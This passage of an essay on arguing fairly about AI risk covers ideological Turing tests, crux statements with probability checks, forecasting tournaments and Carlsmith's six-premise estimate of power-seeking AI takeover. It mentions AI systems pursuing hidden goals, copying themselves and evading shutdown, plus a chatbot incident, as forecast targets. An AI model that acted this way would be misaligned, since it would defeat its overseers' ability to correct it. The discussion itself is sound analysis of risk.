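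Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols (2024), in *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, came closer to Caplan's design. They had 902 Americans write at least 100 words on why they were Democrats or Republicans, with half of them pretending to belong to the other party. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and guessed which were real, for a bonus of up to $4. These readers did no better than chance, even on statements from people claiming to belong to their own party. The best of the researchers' early computer models got about 70% right, so the fakes did differ from the real statements in ways that readers missed.

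Writers also predicted how many readers would believe them, and their predictions did not correlate with the results. If essayists are no better at this, an author's confidence that he has been fair to the other side is very weak evidence that he has.

A 100-word statement is an easy test. As one commenter pointed out, anyone can type "I am a Republican", whereas the judges in Turing's test could ask questions. An earlier experiment on the US health care law known as ObamaCare, reported in *The straw man effect* (Yeomans, 2022), had less encouraging results. People on each side had limited success in describing their opponents' most common arguments and in telling genuine arguments from imitations. Political sophistication improved only their descriptions of their own side. The imitations were also less extreme than the real arguments, which fits the worry that people writing steelmen leave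 out whatever they find unreasonable.

Mastroianni and colleagues suspect that people did well in their experiment because everyone hears about Democrats and Republicans all the time. Few people hear much about why some researchers expect AI systems to resist correction, or why others don't. Someone writing about AI risk will probably do worse than these participants unless he has studied his opponents closely.

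These three experiments measured whether people hold accurate beliefs about their opponents' arguments, and Brand and colleagues also measured goodwill. Among people writing about veganism, 70% of those who passed the strict measure rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. On the relative measure, the figures were 58% and 56%. For Brexit, 41% of those who passed and 38% of those who failed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant. Even the large gap doesn't show that learning the other side's reasons makes people kinder, because kinder people may try harder to imagine those reasons.

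Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, turned the test into a game for 203 people, who defended their own side or the opposite one in a debate or in writing. The game was meant to reduce hostility towards opponents, so it could succeed without changing the players' beliefs about the issue. None of the four experiments tested whether reading a fair summary makes people's beliefs about the disputed question more accurate.

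### Common ground on AI

In April 2025, two groups published rival accounts of the future of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped write "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" predicts gradual change, as with electricity and the internet. That November, the two sides published a joint statement.

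It grew out of a two-day workshop in July, hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, wrote a first draft based on conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. This is a stricter version of Rapoport's sign-off, because each side could change the words as well as approve them.

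Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, list 11 points of agreement. They accept that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, and that in 2029 AI systems might still fail to book a flight. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI systems to act in line with human values, and that AI systems shouldn't control critical infrastructure such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They want companies to be open about safety measures, and think that rapid, secret AI progress could be catastrophic.

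Several of these points correct mistakes that an outsider could easily make in a steelman. The "AI 2027" authors' median dates for AI matching top humans at virtually everything are between 2030 and 2035, though a sceptic might assume that they all expect it by 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, which an alarmed author might miss by assuming that they expect it to stay limited. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they remark that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

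Readers also know that the statement contains only what nobody vetoed. This makes the agreements credible, but a reader who takes all 11 at face value could conclude that the dispute is nearly over. Kapoor and colleagues warn that they disagree "wildly" about the long run. Some of the agreement also comes from definitions. Both sides accept that AI wouldn't be a normal technology if it could do virtually everything people do, faster and cheaper, and companies deployed it within a decade. They still disagree about whether that will happen.

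The joint statement contains no estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and it gives each side's reservations only a few sentences. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written from the "AI 2027" side, disputes six of its opponents' theses. The statement briefly covers one of these, that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. It leaves out another, that society should give low priority to risks it classes as speculative. One reader asked what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. Kapoor and colleagues don't answer that in the statement, though they say they are working on ways to measure which future is arriving.

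### When no opponent will cooperate

Few authors can meet with their opponents for two days, and many won't even get a reply to an email. They can still find arguments beyond those they already have by working from what their opponents have published.

The author should first choose two or three opponents and write down why he chose them. People whom other critics cite are a better choice than someone who wrote a weak recent post. He then reads their replies to critics and their latest statements, since they may have changed their minds. He lists every reason they give, including the rude ones, and notes which they rely on most. Before drafting a reply, he summarises their case from this list, quoting them wherever a paraphrase might soften a claim.

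Next, the writer can test his summary on strangers who hold the view, since they may spare ten minutes even if its famous defenders won't. He mixes it with three passages of similar length by real believers and asks ten people to pick the one by an outsider. If they all guessed at random, two or three would be right on average, and there would be only a 2% chance that six or more were. If six or more are right, he should rewrite the summary. A lower score is only weak evidence that the summary is convincing, because even if each judge had a 50% chance of spotting it, five or fewer would do so 62% of the time. He should also ask the judges which important reason is missing, because they could mistake the summary for a believer's even if it omits half the case.

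If a writer can't find any judges, he can give the opponents' texts to a friend and ask her to list the opponents' main reasons without seeing his summary. Her list will show him some of what he skipped, although she may share his blind spots.

Only then should he add a steelman of his own, and label it. He can rank it with the other objections by how far it moves him. The disclosure might read:

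> I asked two defenders of this view to check my summary, and neither replied. I worked from four of their essays, which I chose because other sceptics cite them most. I found nine reasons, and I answer the three the essays rely on most and list the other six below. Ten people who hold the view read my summary mixed in with three genuine passages, and four of them could tell which was mine. Two said I had missed the argument about insurance, so I added it. The final argument in this section is my own. I find it stronger than theirs, but I don't know of anyone else who makes it.

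The author shouldn't present the two unanswered emails as approval. If one of the defenders replies after publication, the author can add her corrections, date them, and say whether they changed his estimate.

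## Stating what would change your mind

One reader of the joint statement on AI wanted to know what evidence would change each side's mind, which even a perfect summary of both views does not answer. Authors can answer it by naming their cruxes, the claims their conclusion depends on. A crux can be a philosophical premise, but readers can only hold an author to a crux they will be able to check.

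### What a usable statement contains

"I'd worry less if safety research went well" commits an author to nothing. He can decide later what counts as going well, when to look, and how much less to worry. A usable statement gives an observation that other people can check, a date, the author's probability of seeing it by then, and his new estimate if he does. Suppose an author thinks there is a 20% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. He might write:

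> At the end of 2029, I'll check whether independent testers have published a test in which they identified the hidden goal in at least nine of ten AI systems that another team had secretly trained to have one. I think there is a 30% chance of this. If it happens, I'll lower my estimate from 20% to 8%. If it doesn't, I'll raise it to about 25%. I'll report the result at the top of this page in January 2030.

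His other numbers determine the 25%. His estimate today has to equal the average of the two estimates he might hold later, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. The 30% chance of a successful test, which would lower his estimate to 8%, contributes 2.4 percentage points. The other 17.6 points of his 20% must come from the 70% chance of no success, and 17.6 divided by 0.7 is about 25. If he says he would stay at 20% without a successful test, his estimate today should already be 16.4%.

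If good news would reassure an author, its absence has to worry the author a little. This coherence check is useful because authors like to mention only the news that would reassure them.

The check also exposes statements that sound open-minded when the author expects his estimate to change very little. Suppose he thinks the successful test has only a 1% chance of happening. He can still say that it would cut his estimate from 20% to 8%, but if it doesn't happen, his estimate rises only to 20.1%. On average he expects it to move by about a quarter of a point, compared with seven points when the chance was 30%. If he instead names an observation that he thinks has a 99% chance of happening, seeing it can't lower his estimate by even one point.

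Some statements about what would change your mind contradict your current estimate. The sceptic who ended up at 3% in an earlier example can't consistently say that there is a 50% chance of an observation that would take her to 12%, because her current estimate would then have to be at least 6%. If she gives the observation a 10% chance, she should lower her estimate to 2% when it doesn't appear.

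### What a crux leaves out

In the example about AI systems resisting shutdown, three of the author's five arguments assumed that such systems would pursue long-term goals. If he named this assumption as his crux, readers would know that one discovery could undermine most of his case, which they couldn't tell from the number of arguments alone.

Readers still wouldn't know what the author had left out. An author who had found nine arguments against his claim and one who had found two could name the same crux with the same probabilities. Both could pass the coherence check, because it only compares an author's probabilities with each other. If he has read only one side, his probabilities can fit together and still all be too high.

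An author can also choose to publish, out of all the observations that would change his mind, only the one he expects to support his view. He could disclose this by saying how many he considered and listing the others with his probabilities. Readers may also learn from what the list omits. If an essay spends ten pages on economic growth, but no amount of growth would change the author's estimate, he probably wrote those pages to persuade readers rather than to explain why he believes the claim.

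### A persuasion tournament with little persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was also meant to make people with different views learn from each other. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through a four-stage process that rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made others' forecasts more accurate. They still disagreed at the end. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2%.

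Participants in the tournament may not have heard many arguments about AI risk, so their failure to converge may not mean that the arguments are unpersuasive. Damien Laird wrote in his post-mortem that his team seemed to become less engaged during the tournament, with fewer comments and chat messages. Another participant, Peter McCluskey, had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI progress was hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them. He also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Scott Alexander, who reported the lack of convergence in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, suspected that many participants were new to the arguments and had too many other questions to answer to absorb them.

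### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. In the tournament, the sceptics had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved the experts on the concerned side. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

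The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions that took about ten minutes each. They also asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four questions that were more detailed.

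For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and their estimate of the risk if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated what the estimate had to be if the event didn't happen, and asked people to revise any numbers that couldn't all be true. The researchers discarded 13 of 647 sets of answers. Six were still incoherent, and seven implied an estimate of exactly 0% or 100%, which was probably a mistake.

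The results below are medians for six of the questions. At the start, the median estimate of the risk was 0.1% among sceptics and 25% in the concerned group.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
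| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

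(Each figure is a separate median, so a row needn't pass the coherence check.)

The question about AI's effect on economic growth, though often discussed, was worthless as a crux for the median member of both groups. Many participants didn't think that growth had much to do with AI risk, or that 4% growth would be surprising. Each group's most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably trust these peers to notice important new evidence. That is reasonable, but an author who names this kind of crux hasn't told readers what the evidence would be, and no one will change their mind if everyone waits for others to do so first.

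Sceptics also named dramatic events that they thought very unlikely. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents, but gave this only about a 0.2% chance. Someone with those numbers would lower their estimate to just under 0.098% if it didn't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and keep them separate from cruxes for this reason. Red flags are worth publishing as warnings, but listing them doesn't show that the author expects to learn much.

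The best shared crux was the first in the table, whether evaluators find dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake, at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, at 22.9%. Yael's estimate rises to 30.5% if evaluators find those abilities and falls to 19.4% if they don't. Blake's barely changes either way, so the gap between them grows to about 30 points or shrinks to about 19.

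Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to close about 5% of the gap on average, or roughly one point. This assumes a 22% chance that evaluators will find the abilities, a compromise between Blake's and Yael's probabilities. Using Yael's own probability of 31.5%, her expected estimate stays at 22.9%, as the coherence check requires. The gap is expected to narrow because Blake thinks the bad news is less likely than Yael does.

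The project also shows why an author has to give the new estimate that would follow an observation, not just the observation. A concerned participant called Ume would have dropped from 60% to 3% if evaluators found those abilities, because Ume thought that only a system with good intentions would reveal them. Five others in the group would have gone up by 5 to 20 points. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants would have raised their estimates, eight would have lowered them and four wouldn't have changed them. So an author who only writes "watch for explosive growth" hasn't told readers whether that growth should worry or reassure them.

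After eight weeks, the median sceptic's estimate had moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's from 25% to 20%. Six people in the concerned group had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to policy responses to AI, such as regulators taking the risk more seriously, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

Both groups could summarise each other's arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of their disagreement. But the summaries had gaps, even after two months of looking for cruxes together. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the concerned group's list of its own best arguments began with the claim that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, and that the sceptics' summary of those arguments left this claim out.

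Much of the disagreement was about events too far off for any observation by 2030 to settle. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

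Small changes of mind are common when scholars work with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars in other fields who had done so. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. These are the scholars' own accounts, and some may have overstated their flexibility.

The sceptics' answers help explain why forecasters might not become more worried when AI progress surprises them. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave probabilities of only 9%, 7% and 20% to the results AI achieved on three tests, including one in mathematics, while experts gave 21%, 25% and 44%. The sceptics in the 2023 project had said in advance that progress of this kind would hardly change their estimates. For example, the median sceptic's estimate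 would have been 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems and 0.10% if it didn't. Critics can say that the sceptics should care more about capabilities, but not that they are ignoring their own cruxes.

### "AI 2027" and its grades

The "AI 2027" scenario put dates on a much more detailed story, in which AI systems take over coding early in 2027 and lead to superintelligence by the end of that year. It included many predictions about test scores, revenue and computing power that readers could check along the way.

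Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", recommended the scenario partly because Daniel Kokotajlo had written a remarkably accurate forecast in 2021. That forecast had some misses. For instance, it dated US restrictions on chip exports to China to mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. Track records are also selected, because many people made predictions in 2021 and readers mostly hear about the ones who turned out to be right.

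In the best-known criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) attacked the calculations behind the dates. One calculation projects the time horizon of AI systems, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would take. In some of the projections, the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

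Titotal objected that the model's forecast depended very little on its starting point. Suppose the time horizon takes six months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into five years (six months divided by 0.1), so the time horizon becomes infinite after five years whether it starts at one second or one day. The present abilities of AI systems sound like an obvious crux, but they weren't much of one in the model.

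Other readers took the criticism seriously but disagreed about how much it mattered. *The practical value of flawed models* called it phenomenal, and its author had already set the chance of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero when experimenting with the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* was also grateful for it, but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data and that the word "bad" in the critique's title was unnecessary.

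"AI 2027" responded well to criticism by the standards of internet arguments. Eli Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before it came out, and released an updated model in June 2025. Titotal thought the update fixed some of the problems but most of the objections still applied. "AI 2027" also defended publishing a flawed model when no better one exists, partly because other people can then criticise it. One commenter who had access to reviewers' notes wondered whether "AI 2027" would have been better without its supplements, because the scenario was the important part. Authors who agree should say so, since readers may otherwise expect them to change their minds when someone refutes a supplement.

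Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the other predictions were on track.

| Measure | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
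| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. The authors averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. If they had counted every prediction equally, the average would have been 75% and the median 84%. They put the less flattering figure in the headline and the others in the main text, explained their choice in a footnote, and linked to a spreadsheet of all the predictions with numbers. This is good disclosure of selection, because readers who prefer another method can see how it changes the result.

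The authors write that their timelines got longer during 2025. At 65% of the predicted pace, the rapid takeoff that the scenario put in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030. At the time of the grading, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s.

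They hadn't said beforehand how far a slow 2025 would push back their dates, so nobody can check whether they moved them by the right amount. The grading also deals with when advanced AI arrives and doesn't give a new estimate of the chance of catastrophe. A later arrival might leave more time for safety research, and readers would want to know how much that changes the risk.

The authors listed measures to watch in 2026, with the values from the scenario. In it, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation, and AI nearly doubles the speed of AI software research. These are good observations with clear dates, but they lack probabilities and new estimates, although the authors admit that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to be very confident whether the takeoff will begin in 2027.

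It is harder to tell whether the grading changed readers' beliefs, because none of the sources here followed a group of readers to find out. In the comments on the grading, one person was surprised that the pace was as high as 65%, because progress had felt slower. Another was surprised by how badly the prediction about faster research had scored, because AI had improved more than they expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that tracks some of the same trends. According to the AI Futures Project, the survey's respondents expected a score of 88% on the coding test by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%, but they underestimated the revenue of AI companies by about half. A reader could have ended the year more or less worried, depending on which measure she followed.

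### Vague triggers and moved thresholds

Sceptics have made dated predictions too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that nothing "particularly scary" will happen by the end of 2027, beyond hype, and that AI still won't be "meaningfully self-improving". The date is clear, but people who disagree about AI now will probably disagree about whether 2027 was scary. Naming events that would count as scary, or asking someone from the other side to be the judge, could fix this.

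A precisely worded trigger can also fail to test what matters to the author. Both groups in the 2023 project cared about whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown. But learning whether there were four peer-reviewed examples of this by 2030 wouldn't have changed the median person's estimate in either group. Ume thought such examples would be easy to produce. Some sceptics also worried that evaluators could find abilities that were technically dangerous but mattered little in practice, and one suspected that safety organisations had an incentive to do so. Before publishing a trigger, an author should therefore ask whether something trivial could meet it, and whether he would still change his estimate if that happened.

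Thresholds can also move after the results come in. "AI 2027" shared a graph of time horizons that contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace predicted by that graph, but at 104% of the pace its model actually implied, so the same results could count as a clear miss or a hit. Both figures were reported, which is right, because a reader who had relied on the graph would otherwise wonder why the miss was not mentioned.

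They had a similar problem with how much AI speeds up AI research. After they wrote the scenario, a trial by the evaluation group METR found that programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, so the authors lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this change in the starting point was the main reason for the low score, and admitted being unsure how best to handle it. Honest authors will often learn that their starting point was wrong. They can grade the original prediction as written, then add a second grade with the correction.

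Exceptions to a prediction are fairer if the author states them in advance. "AI 2027" predicted that chatbots in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, and a footnote excluded behaviour that users had deliberately encouraged. In July 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked it. The authors list this as a possible counterexample without deciding whether it counts. If they had added the exclusion only after the incident, readers would have had good reason to call it an excuse.

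Most of these statements probably fail because the author never looks at them again. A dramatic event reminds people of a prediction, but when the event doesn't happen, nothing reminds the author to give readers a new estimate. He also shouldn't wait until the deadline to start revising it. In the example about hidden goals, if a successful test was equally likely at any time before the end of 2029, his estimate should already be about 22% when half the time has passed without one.

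Even if he forgets, someone who finds the essay in 2031 can look up whether the testers succeeded and see which estimate he committed to, 8% or 25%. If he had written only that better safety research would reassure him, that reader would be left with the 20% estimate.

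## Publishing critics' reviews with the case

An author who honestly names his crux can still be wrong in ways that only other people would notice. If he publishes critics' reviews with his case, readers learn what the critics noticed in their own words rather than his summary. But readers still see only the critics whom someone thought to ask and who agreed to appear.

### Six premises that multiply to 5%

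*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report that Joe Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, shows how this works in practice. It splits the case for worrying about AI takeover into six premises about what will happen by 2070. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, military strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help those plans. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

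| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems and afford to | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
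| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit all six premises, for example if someone released a dangerous system by accident.

This layout makes the report easy to criticise. Someone who thinks 5% is absurd can say which of the six numbers is wrong, and Carlsmith invites readers to replace the first with their own forecast. A reader who puts the chance that people will be able to build such systems by 2070 at 90%, and accepts the other five numbers, gets 7%.

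### What twelve reviewers said

Open Philanthropy sent reviewers a draft and a form that asked for their probability for each premise. Its *Alignment report reviewer questions* explained that even rough numbers are better than words like "plausible". Carlsmith published 12 of the reviews, some with his replies in blue, and a table of everyone's probabilities and main objections. The figures below are percentages, ordered by overall estimate.

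| Reviewer | Can build | Incentives | Hard to make safe | $1 trillion damage | Loss of power | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
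| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
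| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

(Soares based his overall figure on a version with three premises. His six numbers here are quick guesses from his review, and they multiply to about 69%. The computer scientist may have misread the last premise.)

The median of the 12 overall estimates is 2.75%, about half of Carlsmith's own figure, and the mean is about 17%, about three times his figure. An author could truthfully report only the mean to seem alarmed, or only the median to seem bold. Carlsmith printed all the estimates, so readers don't depend on his choice of average.

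The totals hide much of the disagreement. Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at 2%, but Wallace gives only a 10% chance that anyone will be able to build these systems by 2070, while the engineer gives 90%. On the fourth premise, Wallace gives a 95% chance of a trillion dollars of damage, while the engineer gives 10% because he expects smaller accidents to prompt corrections in time. New evidence that such systems are close should therefore alarm Wallace far more than the engineer.

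Aschenbrenner gives the same numbers as Carlsmith for three premises, but his total is a tenth as large. He expects the technology to arrive later, thinks people will find it easier to correct, and thinks that AI systems nobody corrected would probably have values only slightly different from ours. Each of these differences lowers his total by a factor of only two or three.

Thorstad's total is tiny mainly because of two premises. His probability that safe systems will be much harder to build is 400 times lower than Carlsmith's, and his probability that the damage grows into a permanent loss of power is 80 times lower. He is more confident than Carlsmith that people will be able to build the systems. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* also challenges the mathematical results that some people use to argue that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. One of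 its targets is a model that Soares helped write, so the people in the top and bottom rows of the table disagree about more than these estimates.

No single premise divides the 12 reviewers as a group from Carlsmith. The median reviewer's estimate is at least as high as his for each of the first five premises, and multiplying the six medians gives about 14%, almost three times his total. But most of the reviewers whose totals are below his gave at least one premise a very low probability, which is enough to make the product low. Readers can therefore see that the critics object to different premises, which one overall number per critic would have concealed.

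The written exchanges are more detailed than the table. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares predicted that society would waste any warning it got from an early AI disaster, citing its failure to ban risky virus research after the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but mentioned the reaction to nuclear accidents such as Chernobyl. He also said that if a rogue AI system crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people, he would expect research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough, but he didn't expect one because he thought few AI systems would be capable of so much damage but not of killing everyone.

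They started out disagreeing about how sensible governments are, and ended up disagreeing about the narrower question of whether a disaster of that size is likely to come first. Readers would have missed this if Carlsmith had only listed "society may ignore warnings" as an objection. The narrower question is also an example of what a writer could name as a crux.

### Does the list of premises lower the estimate?

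Soares also objected to the format, because people who want to appear reasonably uncertain tend to avoid extreme probabilities. If they give each premise about 50%, they end up at about 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three, whatever the premises are about. He thinks Carlsmith's 5%, which falls between the two, owes more to this habit than to the evidence. Critics call this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

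Multiplying is correct as long as each probability takes the earlier premises as given, but this is hard to do. Suppose all six premises depend on how competently the world handles AI. There is a 50% chance that it does badly, in which case each premise is 90% likely, and a 50% chance that it does well, in which case each is 10% likely. On its own, each premise is 50% likely, and multiplying those figures gives 1.6%, but the right answer is 27%. If the first premise is true, the world is probably handling AI badly, so the probability of the second should rise to 82%. If the second is also true, the probability of the third should rise to 89%.

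Carlsmith had anticipated some of these criticisms. His report warns that people may judge a premise without imagining they have learned that the earlier ones are true, that adding premises may lower the overall probability, and that his estimate leaves out catastrophes in which a premise is false. He added an appendix with a three-premise version of the argument and versions about humanity surviving. Soares didn't think the survival versions helped, because in them humanity survives if any one of several things goes right. He preferred a version in which several things must all go right, such as having 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research community. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity's chance of survival would be 22.5%.

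Carlsmith replied that humanity might not need all three to survive. He also thinks some claims do require many things to happen, such as the claim that someone will win the lottery and, just afterward, be struck by lightning while a shark eats him. A short argument can hide how many things must happen. An author should split an argument where one part could be true without the others. If one factor strongly affects whether several premises are true, the author should make that factor a premise too.

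The reviewers' numbers are consistent with Soares's objection but don't prove it. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, well below the 65% he gave overall. Soares's figure fell from 77% to 69% when he went from three premises to six. But both may have counted catastrophes that the six premises leave out, and Soares says he did.

Adding reviewers can't remove a bias in the form they all fill in. The reviewers had also seen Carlsmith's numbers in the report, and these may have influenced their own. An author who asks critics for probabilities can reduce both problems by asking for their overall estimate before showing them his own numbers or the list of premises. If a critic's overall estimate differs from the one implied by his later answers on the premises, the author should publish both.

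### Superforecasters, and a move in the other direction

Good Judgment, a company that runs forecasts by superforecasters, later collected 21 more reviews. Open Philanthropy paid for these too, after taking over from the Future Fund, whose parent company had collapsed. According to Carlsmith, the forecasters first worked alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, and gave their final estimates in May 2023. Their median estimate for the whole argument was 1%.

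The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises, at 80%, 90% and 58%, and much lower ones to the last three, at 25%, 5% and 40%. On these numbers, it is twice as likely as Carlsmith thought that people will be able to build the systems, want to, and find safe ones much harder to build. But if that happens, catastrophe is about 50 times less likely than he thought. The superforecasters evidently doubted the catastrophe mainly because they expected people to contain the damage, not because they dismissed AI as hype.

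On a different question, the superforecasters also gave a higher estimate, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe by 2200 from artificial general intelligence (AGI) that people had lost control of, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The later deadline and the assumption both raise the figure, so it doesn't contradict the 1%. But an author could make superforecasters look more or less worried by choosing which figure to quote.

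Carlsmith says the results changed his views somewhat, but not greatly. The written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how much to trust the forecasters' numbers on questions so far ahead, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people are less worried than he is. He also considers the sixth premise partly a question of ethics, on which he has less reason to defer to forecasters.

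Readers can check the first two reasons by reading the reviews and looking up how superforecasters have done, but they can't check the third. Carlsmith accepts that if high numbers would have made him more confident, low ones must make him less confident, by an amount that depends on which he expected. He thinks he would have expected low ones, but he hadn't written down a forecast. An author can avoid this doubt by recording, before any reviews arrive, what he expects the median reviewer to say.

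By May 2022, before these final numbers came in, his own estimate had risen from about 5% to more than 10%. Seven of the 12 reviewers in the table are below 5%, so he wasn't deferring to the typical reviewer. His note beside the six premises gives the new total but no new numbers for the premises. In his replies to Soares, he had said he was considering changing the fifth premise, because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage may be more likely to lose control completely than he had assumed. Doubling that premise to 80% would by itself raise the total to 10%, but readers can't tell whether he did this.

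An author who doubles his estimate has changed it more than most readers will change theirs after finishing the report. If he changes it after critics have reviewed it, their comments are about a position he no longer holds, and he should say which premise he changed his mind about.

### The reviews and reviewers that readers can't see

Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith and funded other work on AI risk, also chose whom to ask. Carlsmith says that the reviews came from "various sources", but not how many people Open Philanthropy approached or how it picked them. The wide range of estimates suggests that it didn't just ask friends. But the median of 2.75% depends as much on who was asked as on the argument. It could have been far lower with a few more philosophers like Thorstad, or far higher with a few more of Soares's colleagues. Before Lifland and Levinstein were added to the table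 in October 2022 and July 2023, the median of the other ten was 2%.

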